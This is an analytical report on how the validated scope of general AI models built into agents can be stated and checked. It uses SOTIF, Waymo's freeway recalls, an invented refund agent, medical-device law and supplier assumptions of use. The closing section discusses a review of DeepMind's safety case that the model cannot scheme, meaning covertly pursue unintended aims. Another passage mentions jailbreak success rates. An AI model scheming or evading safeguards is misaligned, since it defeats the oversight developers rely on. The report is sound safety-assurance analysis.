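# Stating and verifying what a general AI model has been validated for when it is built into an agent

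## How SOTIF works, and what changes when a model becomes part of an agent

A general AI model is trained on broad data, can do many kinds of task and can be built into many different products. It is also called a foundation model or a general-purpose AI model. The organisation that trains and supplies the model is its provider. Integrators (called "downstream providers" in EU law) build the model into their own products. Some of these products are agents, systems in which the model chooses and carries out actions over several steps using software tools.

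A provider tests its model before release in situations its own staff choose. An agent built on the model then works in other situations, with instructions and tools the provider may never have seen. Validation means gathering evidence that a system will behave acceptably in actual use, so a claim of validation is incomplete unless it states the use and the set-up. There is no settled way to write such a claim for a general model, check it, or keep it correct when the model or the agent changes.

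The car industry faced a similar problem earlier. A driverless taxi works well in the conditions its engineers tested and then encounters others on the road. The industry handles this with a method called safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which the international standard ISO 21448 sets out.

### Danger without a fault

Car makers already had a series of standards for functional safety, ISO 26262. It deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug, and rests on the assumption that the function would be safe if everything worked as specified. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers the cases where that assumption is wrong. A system with no fault can still misread its surroundings, react badly to small variations in sensor input, or make a decision that the people around it do not expect. According to the standard's introduction,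 these causes are especially relevant to functions that use machine learning. SOTIF is the absence of unreasonable risk from this sort of hazardous behaviour.

The standard calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency. It can be a gap in the specification, where the engineers never specified what the system should do in some circumstance, or a performance limit, where they did but the system does it too poorly. Either can be present in a product for years without consequence. The hazardous reaction occurs when a specific condition in a scenario, called a triggering condition, sets it off.

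*Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, by Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, adapts a general method of hazard analysis to the standard and works through a small example. A vehicle pulls up to a bus stop after snowfall. Snow hides the kerb (the triggering condition), and the designers made no provision for hidden kerbs (the functional insufficiency). The vehicle drives over the kerb (the hazardous behaviour) and no longer keeps a safe distance from anyone beside the lane (the hazard). Injury follows only if somebody is standing there. Engineers can break this chain in several places by improving the perception of lanes, suspending the service in snow, or moving the stop back from the road.

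The analysis also covers misuse that the developers could reasonably foresee. One example in the standard is a driver who stops paying attention while using a "Level 2" system, which steers and brakes under human supervision.

Suspending the service in snow changes the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), which describes the conditions in which the designers intend an automated function to work properly. An ODD typically lists road types, speeds, weather, times of day and places. It is not evidence that the vehicle performs well in those conditions, and some other mechanism has to keep the vehicle within them.

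The first full edition of ISO 21448, published in 2022, replaced a preliminary specification from 2019. It extended the method to every level of driving automation and added a clause on what happens after release. ISO now marks it as "to be revised". According to the catalogue entry for the second edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), study of a working draft began on 3 July 2026. This is an early stage, and committee and public drafts normally follow. The entry's scope statement repeats the 2022 wording, including the restriction to series-production road vehicles, so anyone who applies SOTIF to a software agent is borrowing the method and cannot claim to comply with the standard.

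### The four scenario areas

Developers who follow the standard sort the driving scenarios inside the ODD by whether they know about each scenario and whether it can lead to hazardous behaviour. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) list the four resulting areas in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. The kerb examples in the table are this report's own additions to the bus-stop case.

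| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1: a dry kerb in daylight | Area 2: a kerb under snow, once somebody has found the problem |
| Unknown to the developers | Area 4: a kerb in an unusual colour, which the vehicle happens to handle well | Area 3: a kerb under fallen blossom, if nobody has thought of it and the vehicle drives over it |

Engineers work to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. When they know a scenario is hazardous, they either change the vehicle until it handles the scenario safely, which moves the scenario into area 1, or restrict the service so that the vehicle no longer encounters it. They first have to find the unknown hazardous scenarios, through analysis, test driving, simulation or reports from the road. "Unknown" means unknown to the developers, so an arrangement of cones that a road worker sees every night is still unknown if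 no engineer at the car company has considered it.

### The cycle, and Waymo's closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, can be described as going through the SOTIF cycle more than once in 2026. On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways after three of them entered a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the United States. The company's July recall report, which describes earlier incidents of the same type, contains none of the standard's terms, so the SOTIF description is an interpretation and implies nothing about how Waymo organises its own safety work.

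The cycle begins with a specification, in which developers describe the function, the system's design, its known limits and the conditions of use in enough detail for the later analysis. They revise it as they learn more. Waymo's function included driverless travel on freeways. According to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026), the company had opened freeway service in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

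Next the developers identify hazards, which are things the vehicle could do that might hurt someone. They assess how severe the outcome could be and decide how much remaining risk they will accept. The standard requires that decision before testing, which makes it harder to adjust the threshold to fit the results. For Waymo, the relevant hazard was a car travelling at speed through a freeway construction zone.

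The third step is to look for the functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions behind each hazard. Waymo describes them in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. In six events on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones that road authorities had planned. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area passed between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed the May events to the system failing to recognise the construction zone, putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is a limit of performance. The misplaced priority looks more like a gap in the specification, since somebody has to decide how hazards rank against each other, though the two are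 hard to distinguish in a system that learns to drive from data.

Another Waymo recall has a clearer triggering condition. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car was following a police officer's directions at an intersection when something briefly obstructed the officer, and a collision followed.

Once they know the weakness, developers modify the function or restrict it. The standard also lists handing control to a person and measures against misuse. Waymo did several of these things. It restricted freeway driving after the April events, and again on 19 May. On 16 June it began installing software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. It also extended the help that remote staff could give a car that had entered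 a zone. Restriction takes effect quickly but reduces the company's service. A software change can restore the service, but someone then has to show that the change works. Waymo also used restriction as a first measure in a recall of 3,791 driving systems that might take a car into standing water, tightening the limits on the weather in which the cars could operate as an interim remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

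The fifth step is testing on known scenarios. Developers test sensing, planning and vehicle control separately, then test the whole system together, and judge how much risk remains from the hazardous scenarios on their list. Waymo's list would by then have included closed ramps and lanes between cones. The July report does not describe the tests done before freeway service resumed on 25 June, so an outsider cannot tell how many arrangements of signs and cones the tests covered.

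Next, the developers estimate the risk from scenarios they have not thought of, usually by exposing the system to a lot of varied driving and reasoning statistically from what happens. They then weigh all the evidence and recommend for or against release.

Monitoring in operation is the last step, and the 2022 edition added it. Waymo's monitoring showed eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to the new recall documents cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The last three happened even though Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to the same documents, cited in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

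California's order came two days after those entries. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety" from repeated entries into zones where people were working. The department cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and one that appeared to try to get around a Highway Patrol traffic break, in which officers hold back the traffic behind them. (Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, but the recall documents fit 9 November better.) The order applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides in all five areas. It continued city rides and freeway tests with trained specialists at the wheel. On 19 November the company filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles. As of 30 November it had no permanent remedy, and the interim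 remedy was to keep the cars off freeways. Claims Journal reports Waymo's statement that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries.

In SOTIF terms, monitoring showed that the June modification had not removed the hazard, and Waymo restricted the cars' operation while its engineers returned to the third step. The October closures may have resembled those of the spring, in which case the scenario was in area 2 all along and the company had wrongly moved it to area 1. Or they may have differed in some detail that nobody had listed, and come from area 3. The published material does not show which explanation is correct. It also gives no failure rate, because it includes the eleven entries in 40 days but not the number of closures that the cars passed correctly. It does show that a completed software remedy is weak evidence that a problem has been solved. In a second case of this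 kind, US regulators are examining whether a Waymo update from late 2025 failed to stop cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, because most of the violations occurred after the company had reported the remedy as deployed.

Waymo has an advantage that few users of general AI models share, because it designs the driving system, runs the service and, according to NHTSA's document, owns every affected vehicle. The June update reached all the cars capable of driverless operation within two weeks. When one company supplies a model and another builds the agent, the specification, test results, incident reports and power to restrict the system are held by different parties.

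### From model to agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An integrator turns it into an agent by adding instructions, tools, memory and permissions. Instructions are text that gives the model the integrator's rules and aims before each task. Tools are ordinary software that the model calls by writing a request in a fixed format. The software carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The model then makes its next call, and the loop continues until the task is finished. Memory is the records that the agent keeps from one task to the next. Permissions determine what the tools may do, for example read a database but not change it. Most integrators also add safeguards, such as filters, spending limits or a person's approval for certain actions. The agent's configuration is the model version together with all of these additions.

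Suppose an online retailer builds an agent on a provider's general model. The agent reads 10,000 customer emails a day, looks up orders and issues refunds of up to 200 euros through a payments tool. One customer writes that a lamp arrived broken. The model calls the order tool, finds that the lamp cost 45 euros, checks the complaint against the refund rules in its instructions, requests a payment of 45 euros and writes a reply.

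Suppose the customer had replied under an old email about a different order, a coffee machine for 180 euros. The model picks up the older order number and refunds 180 euros. No component of the invented agent has broken down. The order tool returned the correct record for the number it received, and the payments tool paid a sum below its limit. The functional insufficiency is that the model is unreliable at working out which order a long thread is about, and perhaps also that its instructions contain no rule for such threads. The triggering condition is an email that quotes two order numbers. If one email in a thousand quoted two, the agent would receive ten a day. Ahlbrecht and colleagues point out that harm in ISO 21448 means physical injury. The loss here is financial, so the standard's concepts fit this case only by analogy.

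The analogy is still useful, and it also shows what is different about an agent, where the seriousness of a mistake depends on the tools. In a chat assistant without a payments tool, the same confusion would produce a wrong sentence, which the customer could correct in the next message. When the provider tested the model, it could not have known whether the model would be given a payments tool. Car suppliers similarly develop some components before anyone knows which vehicle they will go into, and ISO's standard has a short passage on such components.

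Knowledge of the weaknesses is also divided. The provider knows how it trained the model and where the model did badly in the provider's own tests, but it has never seen the invented retailer's emails or refund rules. The retailer has years of such emails but doesn't know how the provider trained the model. The configuration is also easy to change. Someone at the retailer can rewrite an instruction in an afternoon and alter how the agent treats every later email, and the staff wouldn't think of the change as a release.

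The retailer could still write an operational design domain for its agent, for example emails without attachments, in German or English, from private customers, about a single order less than two years old. The thread with two order numbers would then lie outside the domain. That helps only if something detects such threads and sends them to a member of staff.

### Four meanings of "scope"

When people say that a use is "in scope" for a model or an agent, they may mean any of four things. The intended scope is the set of uses that the provider or integrator says the system is for. The permitted scope is the set of uses that licences, contracts and usage policies allow. The validated scope is the set of situations and configurations for which test or field evidence shows acceptable behaviour. The enforced scope is the set of situations and actions that technical measures confine the running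 agent to. An operational design domain (ODD) counts only as intended scope until someone has gathered evidence for it and built technical measures to keep the system within it.

Any two of the four can differ. The table gives one case for each pair, all from the invented refund agent.

| Pair | How they come apart in the invented example |
|---|---|
| Intended and permitted | The retailer wants the agent to tell customers whether a medicine they are returning was safe to take. The provider's usage policy forbids medical advice without review by a professional. |
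| Intended and validated | The retailer opens a shop in Poland and means the agent to serve it. Every email in the tests was in German or English. |
| Intended and enforced | The agent is meant to refund damaged or late goods only. The payments tool accepts a request for any order, whatever the reason. |
| Permitted and validated | The licence lets the retailer switch to the provider's newest model version at any time. The retailer has tested only the old one. |
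| Permitted and enforced | The contract bars the retailer from passing card numbers to the model. No filter removes them from incoming emails. |
| Validated and enforced | Refunds of up to 500 euros went well in the tests. The payments tool refuses anything above 200. |

The last case is harmless, because enforcement is narrower than the evidence. Wider enforcement is a problem because it lets the agent act where nobody has checked its behaviour. In the Polish shop, the intended scope has grown but the evidence has not. A limit may also restrict the agent less than it seems to. The payments tool caps each refund at 200 euros but does not cap the daily total, which would reach 2 million euros if every email led to one maximum refund.

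The same distinctions help describe the Waymo case. In early November, freeway driving was in the intended scope, California's permit allowed it, and no technical restriction stopped the cars from doing it. The incidents put in doubt whether the company had adequate evidence for driving near closed lanes. The state's order took California's freeways out of the permitted scope. Waymo's pause narrowed the enforced scope further, excluding driverless freeway rides in the other states too. The intended scope did not change, since the company said it was working with officials to resume the service. Potter reports that before service resumes, the state wants proof that the system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards, which is a demand for a wider validated scope.

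The invented retailer's validated scope can shrink even if every document stays the same. Suppose the provider replaces the model version behind the service overnight. The retailer's description of the agent, the contract and the 200-euro limit are unchanged, but the test results are for a configuration that is no longer in use. Some of those results may well hold for the new configuration. To find out which, the retailer would have to test again, or the provider would have to tell it what had changed.

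## The view that scope can only be set for one application at a time

Engineers who assess whole systems, such as aircraft or infusion pumps, would expect the invented retailer to have this trouble. In their view, a general model has no safety level of its own, so each finished product built on it needs its own assessment in the setting where people will use it.

The argument is that risk depends on the application, because engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm would be and how likely it is, and both vary with where the model is used. A model that confuses two reference numbers does little harm in a chat assistant, costs money in the invented refund agent, and may give someone the wrong drug if the numbers belong to hospital patients. The model and its error rate are the same in all three cases, so testing the model alone can't distinguish them.

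### Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security firm Trail of Bits, gives the most detailed version of this position. It predates most agents and was written when the general models in the news were GPT-3 and Stable Diffusion. Khlaaf posted it as a preprint in June 2026.

Khlaaf draws a comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements rather than certifying aircraft in general. She argues that most AI audits attempt something like general certification. They measure broad properties of a model without fixing the conditions of use, and the number of possible uses then makes the evaluation intractable. An assessor can evaluate a model for one task without first considering every other task. For a model that will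 serve many fields, "a risk assessment must be carried out for each intended use".

The comparison does not settle how much one "use" covers. Many airlines fly the same certified aircraft design, in different climates and on routes the manufacturer did not choose. If a software company sold the refund agent to 500 shops, one assessment might cover them all, or each shop's refund rules might make it a separate case. Khlaaf gives no rule for deciding which applies.

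She also objects to how AI developers use the word "safe". Many of them treat a model as safe if it is aligned, meaning that it behaves in line with human goals and values. To a safety engineer, alignment is a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. Safety is about the harm the system may cause, including harm it causes while doing exactly what people want. In her driving example, the system requirement is that the car takes up the right lane for a turn. The matching safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could take up the right lane for its turn but violate the safety requirement while getting there.

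The refund agent has the same gap. "Refund customers whose goods arrived damaged" is a system requirement, and an agent that meets it perfectly will still pay a fraudster whose story fits the rules. A safety requirement might be that no customer receives a third refund in a month without a staff member's approval. Khlaaf, unlike ISO 21448, counts monetary loss as harm, so the example falls within her definition. She argues that complex systems with well-meant specifications still cause harm that nobody foresaw, so the risk assessment remains necessary even if a good enough statement of human values would include not harming others.

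### Five categories and one row

To describe an intended use, Khlaaf adapts the operational design domain from automated driving and gives it five categories:

- Application or domain is the field of use. She offers 17 examples, from conservation to law.
- Users and agents are the people involved, including those whose data went into training and those who labelled it. For the "human in the loop" she lists nine separate roles, because a vague promise of human oversight hides what the person is there to do.
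- Vector is the part of the system through which a hazard arises, such as a sensor, the training data, the model's parameters or an interface.
- Protected characteristics include age, disability, race and language. Khlaaf gives them a category because most known harms from AI fall disproportionately on protected groups.
- Assets are things the organisation could lose, such as data, computing power, staff or money.

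These categories help an assessor find hazards, but unlike the weather and road types in a car's ODD, they don't mark a boundary. Nobody could use them to decide whether a particular email lies inside the domain. The retailer would need finer conditions for that, such as one order per email, and Khlaaf encourages organisations to add categories of this kind.

The five categories are the columns of a hazard table. Assessors settle on one application, go through every subcategory, including those that look harmless, and ask what hazards could arise where the subcategories interact. One of Khlaaf's sample rows describes a skin-cancer classifier whose training data under-represents some skin tones, which raises the risk that it misses a cancer. The table below lists her columns as rows and fills them in for the invented refund agent.

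| Column in Khlaaf's table | Entry for the invented refund agent |
|---|---|
| Hazard source | System design |
| Hazard description | The agent refunds the wrong order |
| Trigger event | A customer replies under an old email, so the thread contains two order numbers |
| Application/domain | Manufacturing and commerce |
| Users/agents | End user (the customer) |
| Vector | Data: input data |
| Protected characteristic | None found so far |
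| Assets | Monetary |
| Potential effects | The retailer pays 180 euros instead of 45 |
| Hazard risk index | Severity 4 (minor), frequency unknown |
| Recommended mitigation | Send threads with two order numbers to a member of staff |
| Index after mitigation | Severity 4, frequency unknown |

Filling in the row is useful even where the entry is "none". An assessor going through the list of protected characteristics would reach language, wonder whether the agent misreads customers who write in a second language, and add a row for that. But the table has no column for the model version, the instructions or the tool permissions, so its rows would stay the same if the provider replaced the model.

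The index at the bottom combines a severity number, from 1 (catastrophic, such as a death) to 4 (minor), with a frequency letter, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf puts estimating a hazard's likelihood "beyond the scope of this paper". Her reason is that a model's failures come from what it has learned, and its design determines only how it learns. By contrast, engineers can measure how often a valve sticks because hardware wears out at random and at rates they can record.

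This leaves half of the index blank, and the other half depends on how errors are counted. In one worked example, Khlaaf defines "occasional" as a probability between one in a thousand and one in ten, or as something that "will occur several times". Suppose the refund agent handled 10,000 emails a day, including ten threads with two order numbers, and picked the wrong order in one of those ten threads. One wrong refund in 10,000 emails is well below her numerical band, but it would happen every day. The severity would also change, since one wrong refund is minor but 365 a year come closer to her wording for a critical hazard, which includes "consequential error to many individuals". An assessor has to choose whether to count per email or per year before either rating is meaningful.

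Khlaaf wants assessors to add mitigations and recalculate until they have removed all undesirable risk, but without likelihoods they cannot tell when they have done so. Her method can produce a good list of hazards for an intended use but cannot by itself establish a validated scope.

### Upstream and downstream

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), all at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, name the two kinds of work in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. In upstream safety, developers of general models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon, and add safeguards. Downstream safety is traditional safety engineering, which starts from a hazard in a particular setting and works back to its causes.

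Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers have to limit the force it can apply and make its control software highly reliable. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important measure may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before anyone goes near it. A list of safety measures drawn up for one setting would therefore be wrong for the other, even though the robot is the same.

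Context also determines whether a test result is good or bad. Downstream engineers may aim for no more than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation. Tests of general models have found that attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards succeed in tens of percent of cases. That rate is far too high by aviation standards, but McDermid and colleagues do not conclude that the models are unacceptable, because acceptability depends on the use.

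They are less strict than Khlaaf about what can be learned upstream. They doubt that engineers can properly assess a component before knowing where it will be used, but they suggest that a provider's tests could produce "deviation classes", general ways in which a model departs from what people intended. The integrator would then interpret these for its own product. One such class is distributional shift, where a system receives data unlike its training data. For a self-driving car, the integrator might ask whether road signs in Germany differ from those in France in ways that affect safety.

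A provider might tell the retailer that its model loses track of details in long texts. The retailer's staff could then work through the guide words of a hazard and operability study, a standard method in the chemical industry. They would consider a refund due but never paid under "omission", a refund nobody asked for under "commission", an excessive sum under "too much", and the wrong order under "other than". McDermid and colleagues describe the link as speculative for general models, because it is harder to say what a system with such a wide range of tasks is deviating from.

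Assessing one application at a time misses some risks. McDermid and colleagues describe booking systems for every form of transport failing in the same way at the same time, which could happen if they shared a model. Each operator, considering only its own system, might reasonably have rated an outage as tolerable. McDermid and colleagues would give such questions to national AI regulators, because a shipping or aviation authority has neither the powers nor the capacity to look beyond its own field.

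### Intended use in medical-device law

Medical-device law comes closest to putting the view into practice, since regulators authorise a device for a stated use. Cuatrecasas' *Is my product a medical device?* explains that under EU law the manufacturer sets a device's "intended purpose" through the label, the instructions, the sales material and the clinical evaluation, so advertising can count as evidence of what a product is for. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The clearance applies to the stated indications for use, and a major change of intended use requires a new submission.

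A general model can be built into a device with a narrow purpose. The FDA cleared a DeepHealth product to find and mark suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, and that product is built on a foundation model, though not a language model (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth*, September 2026).

The best-documented candidate for a device built on a language model is UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, which the FDA cleared on 23 December 2025. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, it gives patients "insulin treatment plan instructions based on a healthcare provider-specified treatment plan". It is available only on prescription and is not for people with type 1 diabetes. A clinician sets the kind of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting them and the blood-glucose target.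 Patients report their readings, meals and symptoms by typing or talking to the app, and the software computes the dose from the clinician's settings. The system also enforces part of its intended scope. If a patient reports a symptom that the treatment protocol does not cover, it locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention, according to the summary that accompanies the FDA's clearance letter (2025).

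The evidence supporting the statement of use is limited. UpDoc's maker compared the app with d-Nav, an insulin-dose calculator already on the market, and submitted software documentation, cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could carry out critical tasks without dangerous errors. According to the summary, "No clinical testing was performed". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) traces the product to a randomised trial of a voice-based insulin assistant at Stanford, but the clearance was not based on that trial.

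Sources disagree about whether UpDoc counts as a language-model device. The company says that its product uses "patient-facing large language models", and *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, connects that statement with the December clearance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, was unsure whether the statement and the clearance referred to the same version of the product. The FDA's published documents mention a "Conversation Service" but no language model. In September 2026 a government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices containing AI, but none that used generative AI. The agency may be classifying UpDoc by its fixed dose calculation and disregarding the conversation around it, though this is a guess.

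If a language model does handle the conversation, the main danger Innolitics identifies is that the model will pass on the wrong facts. For example, a patient says her blood glucose is 70, the model records 170, and the calculator works out the correct dose for 170. The public documents contain no error rate for this step. The clearance also includes a plan for changes the company may make without a new submission, including adding languages such as Spanish or Mandarin. The plan requires testing first and forbids any change to the dosing logic. It classes a new language as a user interface improvement, but adding one changes the scope of a model that has to understand what patients say.

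Like UpDoc, many authorised AI devices have little clinical evidence. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that of 1,357 authorised devices that use AI or machine learning, only 34 had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated three on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. Tying authorisation to a stated use settles a device's permitted scope, but doesn't guarantee that the device has been thoroughly validated within that scope.

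An intended use can also be broad. Prof. Valmed, a chatbot that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from a database of validated medical sources, received EU certification as a class IIb device, the second-highest risk class. The German technical association VDE, which helped the company through the process, announced the certification in April 2025 (VDE, 2025). T-Systems' *Certified AI supports physicians in diagnosis and treatment*, a page from a business partner, presents the product as support for medical decisions in clinical work generally. If the formal purpose is that broad, assessing this one intended use would mean assessing the product across most of medicine.

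In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI in medical devices. Under one approach in the paper, as quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, the agency would evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured" and "not the foundation model standing alone". This is the system-safety position almost word for word, and the phrase "as configured" supplies what Khlaaf's table lacks. But the agency also concedes that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, even for one use. It suggests an approach modeled on how doctors qualify, with benchmarks in place of exams and then supervision in practice. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. By early November the agency had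 received hundreds of comments and had not yet written the policy, according to Reuter's (2026) *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*.

### Cost and access

The obvious objection to setting scope one application at a time is the amount of work. If integrators build 5,000 products on one model and each assessment takes 30 working days, the total is nearly 700 years of work, and a new model version might require much of it again. Taken literally, the lists in Khlaaf's table yield more than 30,000 combinations of user role, vector, protected characteristic and asset for a single application. McDermid and colleagues favour downstream analysis, but they call doing it by hand "intractable at the scale of GPAI [general-purpose AI] applications".

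Supporters can reasonably reply that the work is divided among 5,000 integrators, each of which knows its own product, and that the hazards exist whether or not anybody looks for them. The effort can also vary with what is at stake. The FDA's discussion paper places devices on two scales, one running from giving information to acting autonomously and the other from limited to severe consequences. The refund agent would rank high for autonomy and low for consequences, so a short table might be enough. McDermid and colleagues would automate much of the remaining work, for example by injecting simulated errors into models or using general models to search for their own typical deviations, though that research is still at an early stage.

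There is no good reply for products without a definite use. McDermid and colleagues point out that people also apply general models directly to whatever task they have, without an integrator. In those cases, nobody has stated an intended use for an assessor to examine.

Access to the model is the harder problem for integrators. McDermid and colleagues write that downstream safety "requires visibility of the design", which is why developers traditionally do most of the analysis themselves. All three sample rows in Khlaaf's table concern training data or source code. Without access to these, an integrator could discover that a classifier does badly on some skin tones but could not trace the failure to its cause. In medicine, groups representing hospitals and doctors have used a similar argument to push responsibility back to developers. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for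 generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) describes their case to the FDA that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it.

One proposal in the FDA's paper would partly help. The developer of a foundation model could voluntarily give the agency a confidential file about it, much as a maker of gel capsules can disclose the ingredients to the regulator without revealing them to the drug company that buys the capsules. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), such a file would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently.

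A confidential file informs the regulator but not the integrator, and the hypothetical retailer has no product regulator reviewing its refund agent. EU law obliges providers to give integrators some documentation, but to learn more, the retailer would have to run its old emails through the agent and count the mistakes. That could show how often the agent confuses two orders, but not why it does so or whether the next model version will do the same.

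## The view that a model can be supplied with stated assumptions of use

Other industries have long dealt with knowledge split in this way. A company that makes brake controllers or signalling equipment often finishes the design before it knows which car or railway line will use the component, and the customer rarely sees how the component works inside. So the supplier assumes a context of use, gathers evidence that the component behaves acceptably in that context, and hands over the assumptions with the product. Engineers call these assumptions of use, and the customer has to show that its own system meets them.

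In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) accept that safety is a property of the whole system. They still want providers of general models to do part of the safety assessment in advance and state the conditions under which that part holds.

### How suppliers write down their assumptions

In ISO 26262, the car industry's functional-safety standard, a component developed from stated assumptions about its use is called a "safety element out of context". Normally, the car maker analyses the hazards of a function of the whole vehicle and derives safety requirements for each part. A supplier that isn't working on a particular vehicle has no such requirements. *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, by Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues, describes how the supplier instead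 assumes the requirements and the design of the surrounding system, and develops the component to fit them. A car maker that later uses the component checks whether the assumptions are valid for its vehicle. If one isn't, the supplier's evidence doesn't cover that vehicle, and somebody has to change the vehicle or repeat the analysis.

Šljivo and colleagues give the example of software that moves the lifting arm of a construction machine to a preset position and is used in two different machines. Some of its conditions must hold in every machine, while others matter only in some, because an algorithm's accuracy, for instance, can depend on the machine's physical properties. They write both kinds as contracts, each of which pairs an assumption with a guarantee. The invented refund agent would also have both kinds of condition. Every shop needs an order tool that returns the right record, but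 only some shops need the model to handle two currencies.

Clause 4.4.3 of ISO 21448 extends the idea to SOTIF. According to the paraphrase in LHP Engineering Solutions' handbook, *The Guide to SOTIF ISO 21448* (2024), the supplier documents its assumptions about how the whole system will use the element and how the element will affect the intended function. Those assumptions guide the element's development, and SOTIF work on the complete vehicle establishes whether they were right.

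IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has the most developed document for stating assumptions of use, the safety manual. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that the manual is necessary because the manufacturer knows how a component fails but not where it will be used. Even classifying a failure as safe or dangerous is therefore left to the integrator. For example, a valve that fails shut is safe on a fuel line but dangerous on a cooling line.

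Many manufacturers also obtain a certificate, which the standard does not require. According to the association, an element with a certificate but no safety manual does not comply with IEC 61508, and the figures on a certificate may describe only the best case. If customers can configure a product in many ways, the manual has to state which configurations reach which level of safety, and possibly which ones are unsuitable for any safety work. For software, the manual has to list the assumptions behind the design, because the developers could not foresee every function that would depend on the software.

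Railway rules also limit what such documents can be used for. The signalling standard EN 50129, which had a new edition in May 2026, separates generic products and generic applications from specific applications. According to BSI's *Railway Application — Communication, signalling and processing system* (2026), the British version of the standard, one country's railway may accept a generic product because another has approved it, but this does not extend to any specific application. A template from Ireland's rail regulator, CRR, lets a project use the product's generic safety case to support its own, but only the project's own case can lead to authorisation. ERA's *Clarification note on safe integration* (2022), from the European Union's rail agency, requires a risk assessment whenever a railway adds or modifies an element, however small the change.

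Under these rules, the supplier's document saves the integrator work but never replaces the integrator's own assessment. Engineers who want a separate assessment for each application could accept these rules. They disagree with Barrett and colleagues about how much a supplier of something as general as a language model can usefully say.

The car industry's experience gives some reason to doubt this view. Šljivo and colleagues find that ISO 26262 specifies what information an integrator needs but gives no guidance on how to capture or validate the assumptions. *Safety Element out of Context* (Schneider, Brandstaetter and colleagues, 2012), by engineers from Audi, Infineon and other companies, found that requirements based on assumptions are inherently ambiguous, which makes it hard to decide who in the supply chain is responsible for what. Its example was driver software for an electric motor,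 where most quantities have units. A condition such as "emails about a single order" is more ambiguous, because a customer might ask for a refund on one order and mention in passing that another was late.

### A safety case that did not transfer

The closest thing to a component document for a general model is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims its developers did not intend. To scheme on that scale, a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and in DeepMind's tests Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

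Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe a review of DeepMind's safety case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They found it more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model, but they could not tell whether the "AI model" it refers to is the language model alone or also includes the software around it, such as long-term memory, tools and guardrails. The difference matters because tools and accumulated context might supply an ability that the model lacked when DeepMind tested it.

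The environment was just as unclear. The case applied to "internal deployment", without a full account of which teams would use the model or for what purpose. That could mean a few research groups at DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and is responsible for Android, Chrome and Search.

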